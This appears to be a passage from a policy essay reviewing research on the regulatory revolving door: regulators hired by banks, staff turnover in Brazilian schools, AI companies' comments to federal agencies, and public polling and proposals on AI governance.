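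Even if banks hire regulators for their skill, the public may not benefit. Regulators who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to prefer complicated rules, which make that knowledge more valuable.

Agencies also found it increasingly hard to keep people. About 88% of those who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who joined two decades later. People with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than others. Stricter limits on the jobs staff can take after they leave could make staffing harder still, as Japan's no-return rule reportedly did.

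### Firms that hire former regulators

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what happened to financial firms after they hired executives from agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, their study covered 994 listed firms, 31% of which had at least one director or senior executive with experience at such agencies.

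The firms became safer after these hires. In the following quarter, the firm-specific part of their share-price movements was lower by about 7.5% of its average level. They also borrowed less relative to their size and paid lower dividends. Shive and Forster found no such change when a firm hired an executive without regulatory experience, or someone from an agency that did not regulate it. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% on the day a hire was announced, perhaps because investors expected either better management or more lenient treatment by regulators.

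Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators were more lenient in the two years before or after the hire, but they could count only public enforcement actions. Since much of bank supervision is confidential, they conclude only that any exchange of favours is "not flagrant".

It is also unclear whether the new executives made the firms safer. Firms choose when to hire, and a firm might have hired a former official because a regulator had already told it to reduce its risks. Such a firm may have become safer even without the hire. Even if these executives managed risk very well, that would not show that they had been strict while they worked for the government.

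### Why insiders can be both strict and biased

The studies of banks and financial firms therefore mostly support the view that insiders bring skill, while the patent study supports the view that they become lenient. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang add evidence for skill. They found that senior federal regulators who moved between government and business issued more enforcement actions than those who didn't. But the regulators who moved may have held busier posts, and more enforcement actions are not necessarily better for the public.

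These findings can be reconciled, because an ambitious regulator can be strict with most firms, to show ability, and lenient with the one firm he or she hopes to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect such favours because they had data on individual decisions about each firm. The bank studies mostly used averages, which would hide a few favours. Tabakovic and Wollmann also cite research by Elisabeth Kempf that found both effects in one group of credit-rating analysts. The analysts gave slightly higher ratings to firms they later joined, but were more accurate overall.

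The answer also seems to depend on the agency. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that researchers judge the revolving door differently from agency to agency. With SEC division heads, for example, the concern is cultural bias rather than favours to particular firms.

If favouritism is mostly specific to certain firms, an agency can reduce it without giving up insiders' skill. The American offshore regulator has already barred its inspectors from inspecting their former employers. Favouritism towards possible future employers is harder to prevent, because the patent examiners also favoured firms that never hired them. Assigning cases at random and having a second person check some decisions would help more than a list of firms whose cases an official may not handle.

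### What a sudden replacement of staff can cost

Removing insiders also disrupts an agency. Some of the best evidence comes from schools in Brazil, where a new mayor can replace many municipal employees. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. The two groups should be similar in most other ways.

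A change of party led to more replacements among managers and ordinary staff. Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 47th or 48th. Scores did not fall at local schools outside the mayor's control, so a general decline in these towns is an unlikely explanation.

The loss is modest, but it came from ordinary political turnover in a service with many trained replacements. A regulator with a few dozen specialists might suffer more. A failed regulator that hired replacements on merit might lose less, because the Brazilian staff had not been responsible for a disaster and some of their replacements may have owed their jobs to the mayor. New mayors may also have changed other things about their schools, so staff turnover may not explain all of the fall in scores.

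### How companies influence AI policy

Most of the people in these studies were officials making decisions, whereas AI companies in the United States have mainly influenced policy from outside government. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said that companies influenced which issues policymakers considered, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control over what information policymakers received. The interviews show what these experts believed before the companies began planning their own standards body, but they do not measure how much any of these channels changed policy.

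*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one public channel, written comments to federal agencies, much more systematically. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider such comments before adopting it. Legal scholars have worried about "information capture", in which companies gain control by submitting more technical material than anyone else can check. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

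A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how many sources other commenters cited in comments of the same length, as a multiple of that number.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
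| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses supplied less evidence than every other kind of organisation, though more than individuals. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not achieve information capture through public comments alone. They note that industry has large advantages elsewhere, including in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

Companies also comment through their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. The companies' own submissions therefore understate how much evidence agencies receive from industry. Tran and colleagues see a possible division of labour, in which firms write from experience and their associations make the legal argument.

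Citations are also an incomplete measure of what incumbents know. The most useful information an AI developer could give a regulator may be unpublished, such as how often its own safeguards fail. A comment full of such facts would score much lower on this measure than one that cites many familiar articles. The finding still weakens one argument for giving companies a special role, because universities have much more published research to offer.

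About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, and the other groups did so at similar rates. Self-citation was concentrated in a few organisations of several kinds, with 38 commenters (5% of the total) producing 55% of all such citations. Preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% of universities'. Many of these papers may be sound, but a regulator would have to check them without the help of reviewers.

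The sample leaves out most of the public, because Tran and colleagues removed more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals. They also could not measure whether the evidence changed any rule, because many of the proposals have not yet led to one. Research on other fields is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies sometimes answer a comment mainly so that the rule will survive in court.

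### What the public says it wants

Whether people accept a decision depends on both how an institution makes it and what results from it. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) ran a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied how they described international bodies' procedures and performance, then asked people how much confidence they had in those bodies. Both procedure and performance affected confidence, as did democratic, expert and fair qualities within each, which suggests that people don't see expertise and public participation as alternatives. The main limitation is that respondents reacted to short descriptions of distant organisations rather than to a regulator that had just failed them.

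Polls on AI in 2026 show strong demand for outside control. Austin cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites polling in which nearly eight in ten thought government regulation of AI was urgent. In another survey Rose describes, Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. Democrats and independents trusted the government considerably less than Republicans did, which Rose attributes to Republican control in Washington. Such trust could change with an election even if the agency and its staff stayed the same.

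These figures suggest that a standards body run by companies would start with little public confidence, and that putting it under a government agency would only partly fix that. But "independent" can mean several things. A respondent may picture a university scientist with no connection to the industry, when the available expert is someone who left Google two years ago or tests models with free access from OpenAI. The polls don't show whether people would still call that person independent. They also don't distinguish between experts giving advice and experts making decisions.

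### Public values and expert implementation

Rose proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts handle the technical implementation. Legislators would learn what people want through citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and experts would turn this into workable rules. Rose expects this to free experts from constant political fights. Rose works at IBM and used to work at Meta, and so has an interest in a system that leaves implementation to people with technical knowledge, though that does not make the proposal wrong.

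Rose's main evidence is from Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the government introduced new forms of online participation. Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and controlled the coronavirus unusually well in 2020. Participation may have helped, but these figures cannot show how much.

More basically, experts cannot implement values without making further choices about them. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that few people object to principles such as fairness and transparency in the abstract, but applying them requires contested judgements and trade-offs. The drafters of the European code of practice made such a choice when they decided whether developers must always assess the risk of discrimination, although the question looked like a technical one about a definition.

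Cohen and Suzor also warn that whoever runs a consultation can decide what it covers. For example, Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. This gave the public a say in how a model should behave, but not in whether the company should build a more powerful one. Cohen and Suzor accept that consultation has value, but also want people to be able to challenge decisions afterwards. This requires organisations that can act for them, a separation of powers within AI governance, and information that does not come from the company.

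Rose's division of labour is therefore more useful as a starting point than as a boundary. Experts could draft the rules, provided they disclosed their value judgements, and a public body could then review those judgements. This would add little work where the experts' decisions really were technical, and it would give incumbents less opportunity to settle political questions through how they define terms.

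### The comparison these studies do not make

None of these studies isolates the effect of including incumbents who have been blamed for a failure. The patent examiners and bank supervisors were doing ordinary work, and the Brazilian staff lost their jobs because of an election. Tran and colleagues counted what companies submitted, regardless of whether anyone blamed the companies for harm. David's experiments come closest on public trust, but the official in the story had informed on colleagues rather than failed at his job.

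A survey experiment could fill part of the gap fairly cheaply. Researchers could tell every participant about the same accident and the same AI safety rule that followed it, but vary whether engineers from the company responsible had given evidence, drafted the rule, voted on it or joined the agency that enforces it. They could also vary whether the company had admitted its mistakes. The results would show which roles reduce trust the most, at least in people's first reactions.

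The effect on competence is much harder to measure. Researchers would need to compare similar agencies that had failed in similar ways, some of which had kept their staff for reasons unrelated to the staff's ability. Such cases are rare, because a government's decision to keep officials usually depends partly on how good they are.
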